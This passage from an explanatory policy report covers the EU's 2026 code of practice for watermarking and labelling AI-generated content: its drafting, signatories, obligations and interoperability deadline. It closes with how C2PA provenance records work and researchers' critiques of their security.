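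Stability AI is a similar case. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for images because it used Content Credentials in its API, while the Brennan Center marked it down for not covering images that people generate in other ways. Both are right about the facts, but the gap in coverage matters more to the public, since people who want to avoid marks can generate images without them.

Reviewers can also disagree about the facts. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with having a tamper-resistant watermark on its audiovisual content by the end of 2024. But OpenAI told Warner that year that it was still experimenting with such watermarks, apart from one in its voice model, and the Future of Life Institute found only metadata on OpenAI's images in late 2025. OpenAI would have earned the point for images anyway, because metadata was enough. Still, a reader who relied on the credit would have expected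 a screenshot of a ChatGPT image to keep its mark, and it probably would not have.

Better reporting would solve some of these problems. Eight of the 16 White House signatories had published something about how they were meeting the commitments, but Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with the companies' claims and found that the companies often gave no proof. They single out Anthropic's web page for tracking its commitments as a good model because it lists each promise next to what the company has done about it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing a code, saying what they did to meet each commitment.

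If the company writes the report, readers would still have to take its word on whether the marks are there. The Brennan Center therefore recommends that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, with experts from universities and civil society supervising the auditors. *Watermarks Without Verification* describes the technical limits of the newer text watermarks as well known, and argues that the watermarks' value will depend more on who has access to the detectors, what companies disclose, and whether outsiders can audit the systems.

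## How was the European Union's 2026 code written, and who signed it?

The European Commission's AI Office ran the drafting of the EU's code, which took nine months. The office called for participants on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026), and the Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts wrote the code and companies could comment on it, whereas the Biden administration had drafted its commitments mainly with AI companies.

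The AI Office appointed the six, who formed two working groups. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, chaired the group on marks and detectors, which wrote Section 1, for providers. Anja Bechmann chaired the group on labels, which wrote Section 2, for deployers. The law firm Morais Leitão (2026) lists AI providers, developers of marking and detection techniques, associations of deployers, civil society organisations and academics among the participants. The participants therefore included both companies that would have to pay for marks and companies that sold them.

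### From first draft to final text

The experts began work in November 2025. They had 187 written submissions from a public consultation and held three workshops in two days. They published a first draft on 17 December, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues acknowledge in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had too little time to make detailed proposals, and they ask for help with several open questions, including how to mark software code and very short texts.

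The European Commission published the second draft on 5 March (*Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice*, 2026). By then the experts had held five more meetings and workshops and received written comments from hundreds of participants, and EU member states and Members of the European Parliament had also contributed. According to CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*, a last round of meetings preceded the final text, and industry, civil society and researchers still disagreed about how strict the requirements should be.

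The three versions differ on how many marks a file needs, how detectors should work together, what to do about text, and who has to act. In the table, fingerprinting means storing a condensed description of each output so that software can recognise copies later, and logging means keeping a record of the output itself.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marks on images, audio and video** | Signed metadata and a watermark, plus fingerprinting or logging where these fall short | Signed metadata and a watermark, plus a second watermark that anyone can read | Signed metadata and a watermark |
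| **Making detectors work together** | Work towards a shared detector, or put directions to the right detector in the file | Directions in the public watermark, a shared repository, and work on a common interface | A choice of solutions, due by 2 February 2027 |
| **Plain text** | A watermark, plus an option to get a signed certificate of origin | A watermark, except on very short text, with the certificate optional | A watermark, except on very short text |
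| **Developers of underlying models** | Must build in marks before release | Encouraged to do so | Encouraged to do so |

#### Fewer layers

All three versions include signed metadata and a watermark, but fingerprinting and logging became optional in the March draft. In that draft, the experts also added a public watermark so that people could find the right detector even after a platform had stripped a file's metadata. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, concede that such a mark "cannot provide security guarantees". In the final code, a public mark of this kind is one of several options companies can choose from to make detectors work together.

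The final code also made it easier for a company to justify using a single mark. Under the March draft, the company would have needed independently verified benchmarks showing that its technique worked at least as well as the standard combination. Under the final code, it can rely on documented internal testing until recognised benchmarks exist, though the authorities can review the results.

#### A deadline, but no single route

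The change between March and June matters most for compatible marks. Under the March draft, every signatory would have added a public watermark, listed it in a repository shared with the Commission, and helped to build one entry point to all the detectors. The common entry point was still uncertain, because the Commission had yet to assess its feasibility.

The final code has no such common design, so signatories can choose different solutions from a list. But it does set a date by which detectors must work together, which neither earlier draft did.

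#### Text

The clearest evidence of who was consulted concerns the changes on text. According to Uuk, Bontcheva told the news site Euractiv that the experts had discussed the threshold for short texts with major providers. The experts set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (a token is a word or part of a word). Bontcheva said that watermarking harms writing quality only in very short passages.

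The March draft also required at least two layers of marks but didn't explain how plain text, which has nowhere to store metadata, could have them. The final code requires only the watermark for plain text. It also lets companies limit access to their text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because text detection is less reliable. In December, the experts had wanted free detection for users and other interested parties, with no exception for text.

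#### Underlying models

The December draft placed firm duties on companies whose models others use to build products. These companies would have had to build in marks before releasing a model. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the mark would have had to be in the parameters. Bontcheva and colleagues admitted that this protection was "inherently limited", because the secret behind the watermark would be released with the model.

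By March these duties were gone or voluntary. The experts said they had made parts of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) makes the same point about the final code, noting that Article 50 places duties on providers of AI systems, not on developers of models as such. The change leaves a gap, because a company that offers a product built on an unmarked open-weight model has to add the marks itself, but a hobbyist who runs the model at home doesn't have to add any.

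#### Who asked for the changes?

The experts rarely say who asked for a particular change, but industry pushed for a lighter code throughout. In December 2025 the technology industry association CCIA published *AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes*. Smaller providers warned that complex watermarking and detection systems would burden them more than they would large platforms, according to Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office*.

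The law firm Clifford Chance's May briefing, *Making AI transparency work* (2026), came out of a roundtable whose participants included the image generator Black Forest Labs and the video generators Synthesia and Colossyan. The first issue it raises is whether invisible watermarks are feasible and proportionate for every type of content and every setting. The final code has exceptions that fit this concern, such as allowing a single mark for AI built into physical products that keep their output inside a closed environment. It is unclear whether the roundtable influenced them. The code kept the general duty to watermark images, audio and video, and Black Forest Labs and Synthesia both signed it.

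Most of the changes made the code easier for companies to follow. Lobbying may explain some of that, but the experts also had a legal reason to relax the requirements, since the Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act.

### What a signature does

A code like this carries full legal weight only after the EU institutions have assessed it. The Commission issued a positive opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, did the same on 9 July. Companies could sign earlier, but their signatures were conditional on the outcome. According to Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, the code is currently the only EU-wide tool that the two bodies have found adequate for showing compliance with these duties.

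A company joins when a senior executive signs a form for Section 1, Section 2 or both. It has to accept a section as a whole, so a Section 1 signatory can't agree to signed metadata and refuse the watermark. Some measures are optional, however. Signatories have to carry out measures introduced by "will" but can skip those introduced by "encouraged" or "may".

In return, the European Commission promises in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement for signatories will focus on "monitoring adherence to the code". An authority would start by checking whether the company has done what the code requires, which is easier for the company to predict than whether its marks will be judged good enough under the Act. Reed Smith adds that authorities may treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set fines.

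Authorities can still investigate a company that signed the code and find that it broke the law, and companies that don't sign remain bound by Article 50(2).

Signatories and non-signatories may differ most in practice on compatibility. Article 50(2) requires every provider's marking technology to be interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible", but the Act doesn't specify what that involves. The code sets the deadline of 2 February 2027. A company that hasn't signed could argue that no workable solution exists yet, or that a different one is enough. That argument would be harder to sustain if most of its large competitors had a solution running by February.

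On 20 July the Commission also published final guidelines on who and what Article 50 covers. According to Reed Smith's summary, providers don't have to mark translations, source code, short outputs, or output that only other machines read. Some business tools are also exempt, but only if the output is not meant to leave the organisation, the setting is controlled, and there are safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The source code exemption settled one of the questions the experts had left open in December. The guidelines came out a week before the deadline for joining the first public list of signatories, so companies had little time to read them before deciding.

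Neither document settles every question of responsibility. Slaughter and May give the example of someone who strips a provider's robust marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely. It could be hard to determine who is liable and how to divide liability along the supply chain.

This code is separate from the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

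### When the duties began

The new rules started to apply on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026). Less than a week earlier, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, gave older systems the four-month extension, until 2 December. The package was still awaiting adoption when the code came out in June, so companies with existing products couldn't yet be sure of the extra time. The extension covers only the duty to mark content and make it detectable. Deployers had to start labelling deepfakes and certain texts in August, even if they used an older generator.

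*AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), an article in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, reported on 2 December that the duty to mark text, images, audio and video took effect that day, alongside a ban on intimate deepfakes. It is too early to know how strictly authorities will enforce the duty for older systems. An unmarked picture from a test in October, for example, doesn't by itself show that a provider broke Article 50(2), because the system that generated it may have been on the market before August, in which case the provider still had time to comply.

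Providers don't have to mark output that they made available before August. Unmarked AI content will therefore keep circulating, even if every provider complies from now on.

### Who had signed by November

According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and about half of them were small, young companies. The Commission's list of 18 November has 266 organisations, about 40% more. Of these, 103 signed Section 1 and 219 signed Section 2. These two figures add up to 322, so 56 organisations signed both sections and 47 signed only Section 1.

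Of the 266 organisations that signed the code, 163 signed only the part on labels, so the total overstates how many companies have promised to mark AI content. Those 163 include news sites, advertising agencies, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

The 103 signatories to Section 1 are also varied. They include Lufthansa, the Barcelona Provincial Council and several companies that, judging by their names, work in recruitment or training. Some of these may offer a chatbot or writing tool under their own name, which could make them providers even if another company developed the model. Other signatories, such as Label4ai and TrustOriginality.ai, appear to sell tools for marking or checking content.

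Still, the list includes many more of the companies that matter than Canada's does. The table groups well-known developers by the products they are best known for:

| | On the Section 1 list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose models and assistants** | Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Amazon, Apple, xAI |
| **Images** | Black Forest Labs, Bria, Getty Images | Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI |
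| **Video** | Synthesia | Runway |
| **Voice** | Resemble AI | ElevenLabs |

The companies behind several of the most widely used chatbots have signed, but the list of signatories is less complete for companies that specialize in images, video and voice, where realistic fakes are a bigger concern. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, have not signed.

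Only six of the 16 companies that signed the earlier White House commitments are on the Section 1 list: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the eight that made audio or image models when Wang and colleagues scored them, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Stability AI have not.

City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no 'silver bullet'* describes xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, as the only major developer of large language models that didn't sign. But Amazon also develops such models and isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

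Some companies that aren't on the list, such as Amazon and Adobe, still mark their content. Google names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in its work to spread SynthID. Of these five, only OpenAI has signed Section 1, so some companies may end up with compatible marks without joining the code.

### Why companies signed or stayed out

Google announced its decision on 24 July, three days before the deadline for the first list. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents the signature as a continuation of the company's existing work with C2PA and SynthID. That helps explain the decision, because the code requires signed metadata and a watermark, and Google already had both. Signing probably took less work for Google than it would for a company starting from nothing.

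Google had reservations too. Massin, who heads its government affairs work with the EU institutions, warns that more regulation could conflict with Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification while the technology is still evolving. She also worries that "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" could flood online content and make it harder for people to get clear context.

The concern about labels is reasonable, but it has little bearing on the main promise in Section 1. A file could have several invisible marks and still appear with one label or none.

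Anthropic told users that it was adding its new text watermark to comply with the AI Act, alongside several other major providers, and that other signatories would watermark text as well. This may have been partly a reply to its critics. Some Claude users feared that people would mistake their own writing for AI text because Claude had edited it, and others argued that watermarking must make the writing worse. If competitors have made the same promise, users have less reason to leave over a watermark. OpenAI, which once held back a text watermark partly for fear of losing users, also described marking text as part of its commitments under the European rules, according to City AM.

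Companies that signed only Section 2 had different motives. The advertising group Dentsu called itself the first global marketing and advertising holding company to sign, and said it wanted to help set an industry standard for transparency. Being publicly listed as a signatory also has some commercial value for an agency that depends on its clients' trust.

It is harder to know why companies stayed out. The Commission's list doesn't show whether a company refused, is still deciding, or believes the code doesn't suit its products. A company may also prefer to design its own measures and defend them to the authorities, which the law allows.

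A company's general attitude to EU rules doesn't explain much about whether it signed the 2026 code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Amazon signed the 2025 code and Meta refused, claiming that it restricted innovation. Meta then signed the 2026 code on marking, while Amazon did not. Among Amazon, Meta and xAI, only xAI has been consistently reluctant. It agreed to just the safety and security chapter in 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and has not signed the 2026 code at all.

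### The task forces

The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September 2026 to share good practice, give feedback on how the measures are working, and improve the technology. Membership is optional. The Commission's page with the November list still described them as due to launch in September, so it doesn't confirm that they have started work.

The group on marking could have more influence than its optional status suggests. There are no recognised benchmarks yet for the performance of marks and detectors, so signatories test their systems against internal benchmarks and industry practice. The AI Office can endorse common benchmarks after consulting the AI Board and the task force. Signatories would therefore help shape the tests that authorities later use to judge them. They know the technology best, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass. The code's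 drafters hope that researchers and civil society organisations will also take part.

The task force is also the obvious place for signatories to coordinate their solutions before February 2027. If it started in September as planned, members had about five months to do so. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. Signatories have also committed to adopting any common standards that emerge between reviews, where technically feasible and needed for their systems.

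## What must signatories of the European code do?

Under Section 1 of the EU code, signatories make four commitments: to mark AI content, to let people detect the marks, to make sure that marks and detectors work well enough, and to test and document all of this. Section 2 covers visible labels. *Watermarking* (2026) describes the code as translating Article 50(2)'s general requirements into operational commitments.

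The only measures signatories have to carry out are those introduced by "will", and authorities monitor them. The word "may" introduces either an optional measure or a choice about how to carry out a required one.

### Two marks for files, one for plain text

Signatories must put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in images, audio and video, and in text inside files such as PDFs and Word documents. Bontcheva and colleagues justify requiring both on the grounds that in most cases no single existing technique meets all the law's requirements, especially for content that can spread online. However, the law itself allows a provider to rely on one technique if the overall result is good enough, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

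The metadata has to record whether AI generated or altered the content, with a time stamp if the system has access to the time. The company also has to keep its signing keys secret unless that isn't possible, for example because the software runs on a user's own computer.

The code requires only a very short record. It encourages companies, but does not oblige them, to include the names of the AI system and its provider, whereas the White House commitments called for a mark that identifies the service or model. The digital signature should still let a checker verify which company signed the record.

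The watermark must be hard to separate from the content. A company can add it during generation or afterwards, and can use one from a specialist supplier or from the developer of the underlying model.

The code requires only a watermark on plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues expect this threshold to fall as techniques improve. The European Commission's guidelines exclude only much shorter outputs from the law, such as single words and image captions. A chatbot's 100-word reply therefore seems to fall under Article 50(2) even though the code requires no mark on it. The code probably exempts such short text because the law requires only what is technically feasible, and the drafters concluded that watermarks often fail on text of this length.

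The distinction between plain text and text in a container is also unclear. The code's glossary lists HTML files as text in a container but text shown on a website as plain text. The same news summary could be either, depending on whether a reader saves the page or copies the words.

Small edits don't need a mark. Under the guidelines, slightly cropping or brightening a real photograph of a street would not count as altering it, but using AI to add floodwater would, because the new element changes the picture's meaning.

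### Metadata that is already in the file

Signatories must make their best efforts to keep any metadata already in a picture that someone uploads to their AI tool, if their software can recognise it under an open standard. They can change the metadata where legitimate processing requires this. If a photographer's file has Content Credentials and an editor asks a signatory's tool to add a flood, the tool shouldn't simply discard the credentials. The measure covers only metadata, so a signatory wouldn't breach it if its tool redrew the pixels and destroyed another company's watermark.

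Signatories also have to prohibit users, in their terms of use or documentation, from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata, but they don't have to guarantee that users obey. They can't offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks.

The biggest gap concerns social networks. The code encourages but does not require signatories that run a platform to preserve the metadata on AI content there. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, have all signed Section 1. They could still strip metadata from uploads, as the eight platforms in The Washington Post's test did, without breaking the code. Slaughter and May write that the code provides "limited comfort" about how transparency would survive in a fragmented online environment.

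The drafters probably had little legal room for a stricter rule. According to the European Commission, platforms that only distribute other people's AI content have no duties under Article 50 of the AI Act, and the code isn't supposed to go beyond the Act.

### A free detector for each mark

According to the European Commission's guidelines, providers that mark content still do not comply with Article 50(2) if people have no way to detect the marks. An internal detector, like OpenAI's original one for Sora, would therefore no longer be enough.

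Signatories need a detector for each type of mark they use. They can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification that lets anyone build a detector. If the general public might see the content, the public must be able to use the detector. Signatories can restrict access only when safeguards keep the content within a limited group, as in some professional settings.

The code also has detailed rules about how detectors treat their users:

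- **Price.** Detectors are free, with a narrow exception for smaller providers.
- **Results.** The detector has to present results that a layperson can understand and, where feasible, indicate whether they come from metadata, a watermark or something else.
- **Records.** Users can download a signed copy of the result, with a time stamp and a code computed from the file. A journalist could use this to show later what a check found.
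- **Privacy.** The company has to delete uploaded content immediately after the check. It can't use the content for unrelated purposes, which matters to anyone checking a leaked picture.
- **Continuity.** A company that replaces its detector has to make sure that the new one can read its old marks. If it shuts down without a replacement, it has to give the detector to the authorities.

#### Who can check text

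The main exception to public access is for text detectors, which signatories may limit to verified experts with a legitimate need. These include journalists, researchers, authorities, fact-checkers, educational organisations and civil society groups. The restriction is meant to last only until better detectors become established.

The restriction protects people from some false accusations, but if a university gets access to a detector and uses it on an essay, the student who wrote the essay might have no way to repeat the check.

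Even an open detector helps only people who decide to use it. The Act requires that people receive information about AI content no later than when they are first exposed to it. For marks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when somebody opens the detector to verify the content. Viewers who scroll past the flood picture without suspecting anything won't get this information unless the platform or the person who posted the picture adds a label.

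### The four quality requirements

Article 50(2) requires marks and detectors to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. The code turns these words into things that companies have to check:

| Requirement | What it means | What signatories have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective** | People can get a detection result and understand it | Assess the detector from the user's point of view |
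| **Reliable** | The detector gives accurate results on unaltered content | Measure error rates on varied samples, including content from other sources |
| **Robust** | The detector still works after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks | Repeat the measurements on altered and attacked content |
| **Interoperable** | People can detect AI content whichever company's mark it has | Follow the steps in Measure 3.4 |

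The ordinary changes include compression, cropping, rotation and screenshots. They also include printing a picture and scanning it, playing a recording aloud and re-recording it, and translating a text into another language and back. For deliberate attacks, signatories must consider attempts to remove, alter or copy a mark, but they decide which threats are plausible for their product.

A company's marks have to meet the requirements in combination, so it is acceptable for a screenshot to remove the metadata as long as the watermark survives.

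#### No numerical limit on errors

Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", but the code doesn't specify how low. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's text detector, which caught fewer than half of the watermarked passages in Romanian, would meet the requirement.

There is a reasonable case against a fixed limit on error rates, because achievable rates differ between images and text, between languages, and between long and short passages, and a limit from 2026 could soon be too lenient. But without a limit or a common test, two companies could both report low error rates even if, for example, one included heavily cropped images in its detector tests and the other used only light compression.

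### Measure 3.4: making detectors work together

Measure 3.4 aims for marks and detectors to work "seamlessly across multiple systems, actors, contexts and technical implementations", so that people can detect AI content whichever technique a company uses. The measure introduces its requirements in stages because signed metadata was the only type of mark with relevant standards when the code came out.

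Signatories have two duties as soon as Article 50(2) applies. First, they have to follow established standards or best practices for metadata, so that anyone can read it. The measure doesn't name a standard, but C2PA's is the obvious candidate. Second, they have to publish information for the Commission and other interested parties on how to access their detectors for other marks, including watermarks, and how to build those detectors into other tools. The code encourages them to put this information on their websites and in any public registries that others create.

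By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to put at least one of these solutions in place for their watermark detectors:

1. **A common access method.** This is a publicly available, industry-standard interface that lets a checking tool send a query to the right company's detector and interpret the answer.
2. **A signpost.** This is a publicly readable sign in the content itself that indicates which detector to use. The company also has to take reasonable steps to let others build that detector into their own checks.
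3. **A shared detector.** A group of signatories runs one detector that recognises all their output. Any other signatory has to be able to join, including small firms, and the detector has to work with detectors outside the group.
4. **Another solution.** A company can use a different method if it makes signatories' detectors work together about as well as the first three would.

The solution a company chooses must not make other watermarks in the content less robust, and it must have safeguards against misuse. Signatories must also cooperate in good faith with the Commission and others on better solutions and standards.

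#### How firm is the deadline?

The paragraph with the deadline mixes soft and firm wording. It begins with a request that signatories "work towards a minimum level of interoperability", which sounds like the vague promises of 2023, but it also includes a commitment that they "will implement an interoperability solution" by 2 February. A company that had only attended meetings by then would not have met that commitment.

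Bontcheva and colleagues are less clear about how much a solution has to achieve. They don't specify how many other companies' detectors it should work with, or what share of searches should reach the right one. The measure also doesn't require a common watermark, so every signatory can keep its own.

Signatories don't have to choose the same solution either. Suppose one company adds a signpost, a second joins a shared detector, and a third uses a common access method. All three could meet the deadline, but someone checking a suspicious picture might still have to try several methods. To reduce this risk, the code requires shared detectors to work with others and allows the common access method to support signposts. Whether the solutions work together will depend on what companies build.

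The deadline for watermark detectors has no exception for text, but companies can still restrict their text detectors to experts. A common route could therefore lead a member of the public to a detector they aren't allowed to use.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines set the more ambitious goal of having providers rely on publicly available, industry-standard detection that any third party can implement, ideally on a person's own device. Until such standards exist, providers may use their own detectors as long as these work with other providers' detectors.

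### Testing, records and supervision

Signatories have to test their marks and detectors before they launch a system and regularly afterwards, in conditions that resemble real use. They also have to:

- keep an up-to-date document that describes, at a high level, how they carry out each measure
- make proportionate efforts to train the staff responsible
- correct substantiated problems that they find themselves or that relevant outsiders report
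- give the authorities this documentation, and access to their marks and detectors, in response to a reasoned request.

The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT and Gemini. National authorities supervise most other systems. The European Commission says that anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the rules can complain. An outside researcher who finds unmarked images could therefore file a complaint as well as publish the result.

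The code doesn't require an independent audit. Signatories may bring in outside experts, for example to attack a watermark, but they can also do all the testing themselves. They also don't have to publish their error rates or the document describing their compliance. The authorities can ask for much more than the public can see, which is an improvement on the White House commitments. Outsiders would still struggle to compare companies.

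*Watermarks Without Verification* finds similar gaps in Article 50 itself. The law doesn't require companies to evaluate marks under a shared protocol, submit to independent audits, or offer detection through interfaces that they don't control. The code only partly closes the last gap, because a company that runs an online service instead of publishing a full specification still controls who can check its content.

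### What signatories can skip

Some of the measures that could help people most are optional:

- **Fingerprinting and logging.** Companies can't use these as a substitute for marks. If they use them as an extra, they can store only output data, and users must have control over what the company keeps and for how long.
- **Forensic detection.** This is software that looks for traces of AI generation in content without marks. The drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the law's requirements.
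- **Details of edits.** The code encourages companies to record what their tool did to a picture, such as removing an object. Without this, a checker may learn that AI altered a photograph but not how.
- **A labelling button.** The code encourages providers to let users add a visible label when they generate content. Slaughter and May give the example of a shop that uses another company's AI for a marketing campaign and needs an easy way to label the results.
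- **Public education.** The code encourages companies to explain how to use detectors and interpret their results. This goes further than Canada's code, but it remains voluntary.
- **Detection inside platforms.** The code encourages signatories to work with others to put their detectors directly into the services where people see and share content.

### Allowances for small firms, open-source systems and closed devices

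Small companies still have to mark their content, but their documentation and training can be proportionate to their size and resources. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may also charge a reasonable fee for its detector if running it is expensive and a single user sends an unusually large number of requests. Authorities, journalists, researchers and civil society groups never have to pay.

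A small firm isn't exempt from the requirements just because it lacks money or staff. The European Commission treats technical feasibility as objective and independent of an individual provider's resources, although authorities can consider the cost of a solution. Small firms face lower maximum fines because the Act caps their fines at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is lower, while for other firms the higher limit applies.

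Reed Smith notes that open-source systems remain subject to Article 50. Their main allowance is that the provider doesn't have to ban metadata removal in the licence, because open licences generally let people modify the software. The provider only has to tell users in the documentation that leaving metadata in place is good practice. Companies that use open-source marking tools can also write less documentation, because they only need to cover what isn't already public.

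Physical products that keep their output in a closed environment need only one mark. The European Commission gives the example of a car's navigation system, whose output mainly provides instructions. If that mark is metadata, the product is also exempt from the robustness requirement. The guidelines separately exempt some content that exists only for a moment, as in a video game, if marking isn't technically feasible and people know that AI generated it.

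### An example: an image generator with three million users

Suppose a company launched an image generator in 2025 and has since signed Section 1. It has three million monthly users and buys its watermarking technology from a specialist supplier. The marking duty in Article 50(2) has applied to the generator since 2 December 2026, because it was on the market before August 2026. If the company had launched it in September 2026, it would have needed everything in the following list on launch day.

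By 2 December, the company needed:

- signed metadata in every image file it produces in a format that supports metadata, following an established standard
- an imperceptible watermark in every image
- software that keeps recognisable metadata when users upload existing pictures
- terms of use or documentation prohibiting deliberate removal of metadata
- a free public detector for both marks, with clear results and immediate deletion of uploads
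- error rates for its own images and for other pictures, before and after changes such as cropping and screenshots
- an assessment of how well the marks resist removal and forgery
- public information on how others can access its watermark detector
- a document describing how it complies, and trained staff.

The company can't charge for its detector because it has too many users. It can rely on its supplier's test results only if the supplier's technology and tests meet the code's requirements. It doesn't have to publish those results, hire an auditor, put a visible label on the images or keep copies of them.

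On 2 February 2027, the company must still do everything on the list, and its watermark detector must also be part of an interoperability solution. The company can probably do this most easily through its supplier, which could connect its detector to a common access method or add a signpost to each image. Someone who finds one of the company's images online, stripped of its metadata, should then be able to reach the right detector without knowing which generator made the image.

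The code lets a company use another firm's technology, but the company remains responsible for the result. If its supplier isn't ready by 2 February and it has no alternative, the company will miss the deadline.

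## What would make different companies' marks compatible?

To read another company's mark, people need to know its format and have any key it requires. Signed metadata is easy to share because C2PA publishes the format and nobody needs a secret to check a record. Watermarks are usually hard to share because the secret needed to detect one would also help people tamper with it.

Fábrega and colleagues write that the variety of marking methods and the lack of consensus hinder interoperability. In the EU code, Bontcheva and colleagues see a need for watermarking standards "both at technology and interface levels". Companies could adopt the same watermark, or keep their own and agree on how to find and query each other's detectors.

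### What a C2PA record contains

Suppose an image generator attaches Content Credentials to the picture of the flooded high street. The record and the check work like this:

1. **Statements.** The generator's software writes a set of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. For the flood picture, these might be that an AI model created it and which software was involved.
2. **Hash.** The software computes a hash, a short code derived from the bytes of the file. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, so the hash ties the record to this exact file.
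3. **Signature.** The software bundles the statements with the hash and signs them with the company's private key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
4. **Certificate.** A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, issues a certificate linking the public key to the company.
5. **Trust list.** C2PA publishes a list of the certificates at the top of these chains. Checking tools are supposed to trace the signer's certificate back to this list, on which the software engineer Sean Goedecke counted only 26 certificates.
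6. **Check.** A tool recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and traces the certificate. If all three steps succeed, it shows the statements to the user.

The company can publish its public key without helping anyone forge its signature. If a new company's certificate traces back to the list, any tool that supports the standard should be able to read its records, so the company doesn't need an agreement with every maker of checking tools.

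The hash makes the record fragile, though, because saving the picture in another format changes its bytes and breaks the link, even if the picture looks the same. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes AI watermarks as functionally opposite to digital signatures because a signature should break when someone alters the content, while a watermark should survive.

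A format that anyone can read also creates a privacy risk. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker wants to send damning footage to reporters anonymously, but her production software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The footage could therefore identify her, even though she never used AI. The EU code does not require personal details in the metadata, and it encourages companies to keep any they include separate from the AI disclosure.

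### Can people rely on the shared format?

The most critical analysis of C2PA is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They examined the specifications, several checking tools and the product certification programme, and applied formal methods (mathematical analysis of what a protocol guarantees) to the core of the system.

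C2PA makes two security claims: that tools can detect tampering with a record, and that they can detect changes to the protected parts of a file. The researchers add three goals that they consider essential:

- The software that signs a file and the tool that checks it should agree on the time of signing.
- Different tools should reach the same verdict on the same file.
- The protection should cover the whole file.

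They conclude that C2PA currently achieves none of the five.

The most important of these failures for compatibility is that checking tools can give opposite results for the same file. A photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, the researchers found that Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified tool reported it as invalid, even though both tools read the same open format. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

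C2PA makes checks for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the checks are essential and that a different method would protect privacy better. They also found that some timestamps and unprotected parts of a file can change without detection, and that records can become impossible to verify as they age. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Certification doesn't prevent these problems, because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products.

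One flaw accounts for much of the "none of the five" result, which makes it sound worse than a list of separate failures would. If a tool accepts a key that its owner has revoked, all the other guarantees fail too. The researchers have no complaint about the underlying cryptography, and stricter checks for revoked certificates would fix a large part of the problem. Their verdict has become harsher since February, when the abstract for the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026) described C2PA's claims as tamper-evident but argued that this was not enough.

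C2PA adopted some suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues in version 2.3 of its specification, in January 2026, but they say that version 2.4, in April, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a reply.

The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures and legal evidence. The EU code uses metadata for the more modest purpose of showing that AI generated or altered a file. A wrong timestamp matters less for that purpose than in court, but it still matters if validity checks on the same record give contradictory results.

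#### When the record and the watermark disagree

A signature can also be valid when the statement it covers is false, because it shows only that nobody has changed the record since a particular key signed it. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced images whose records were cryptographically valid and did not mention AI, while a watermark in the pixels identified them as AI-generated. Each mark passed its own check, and the researchers knew of no tool in use that compared the two.

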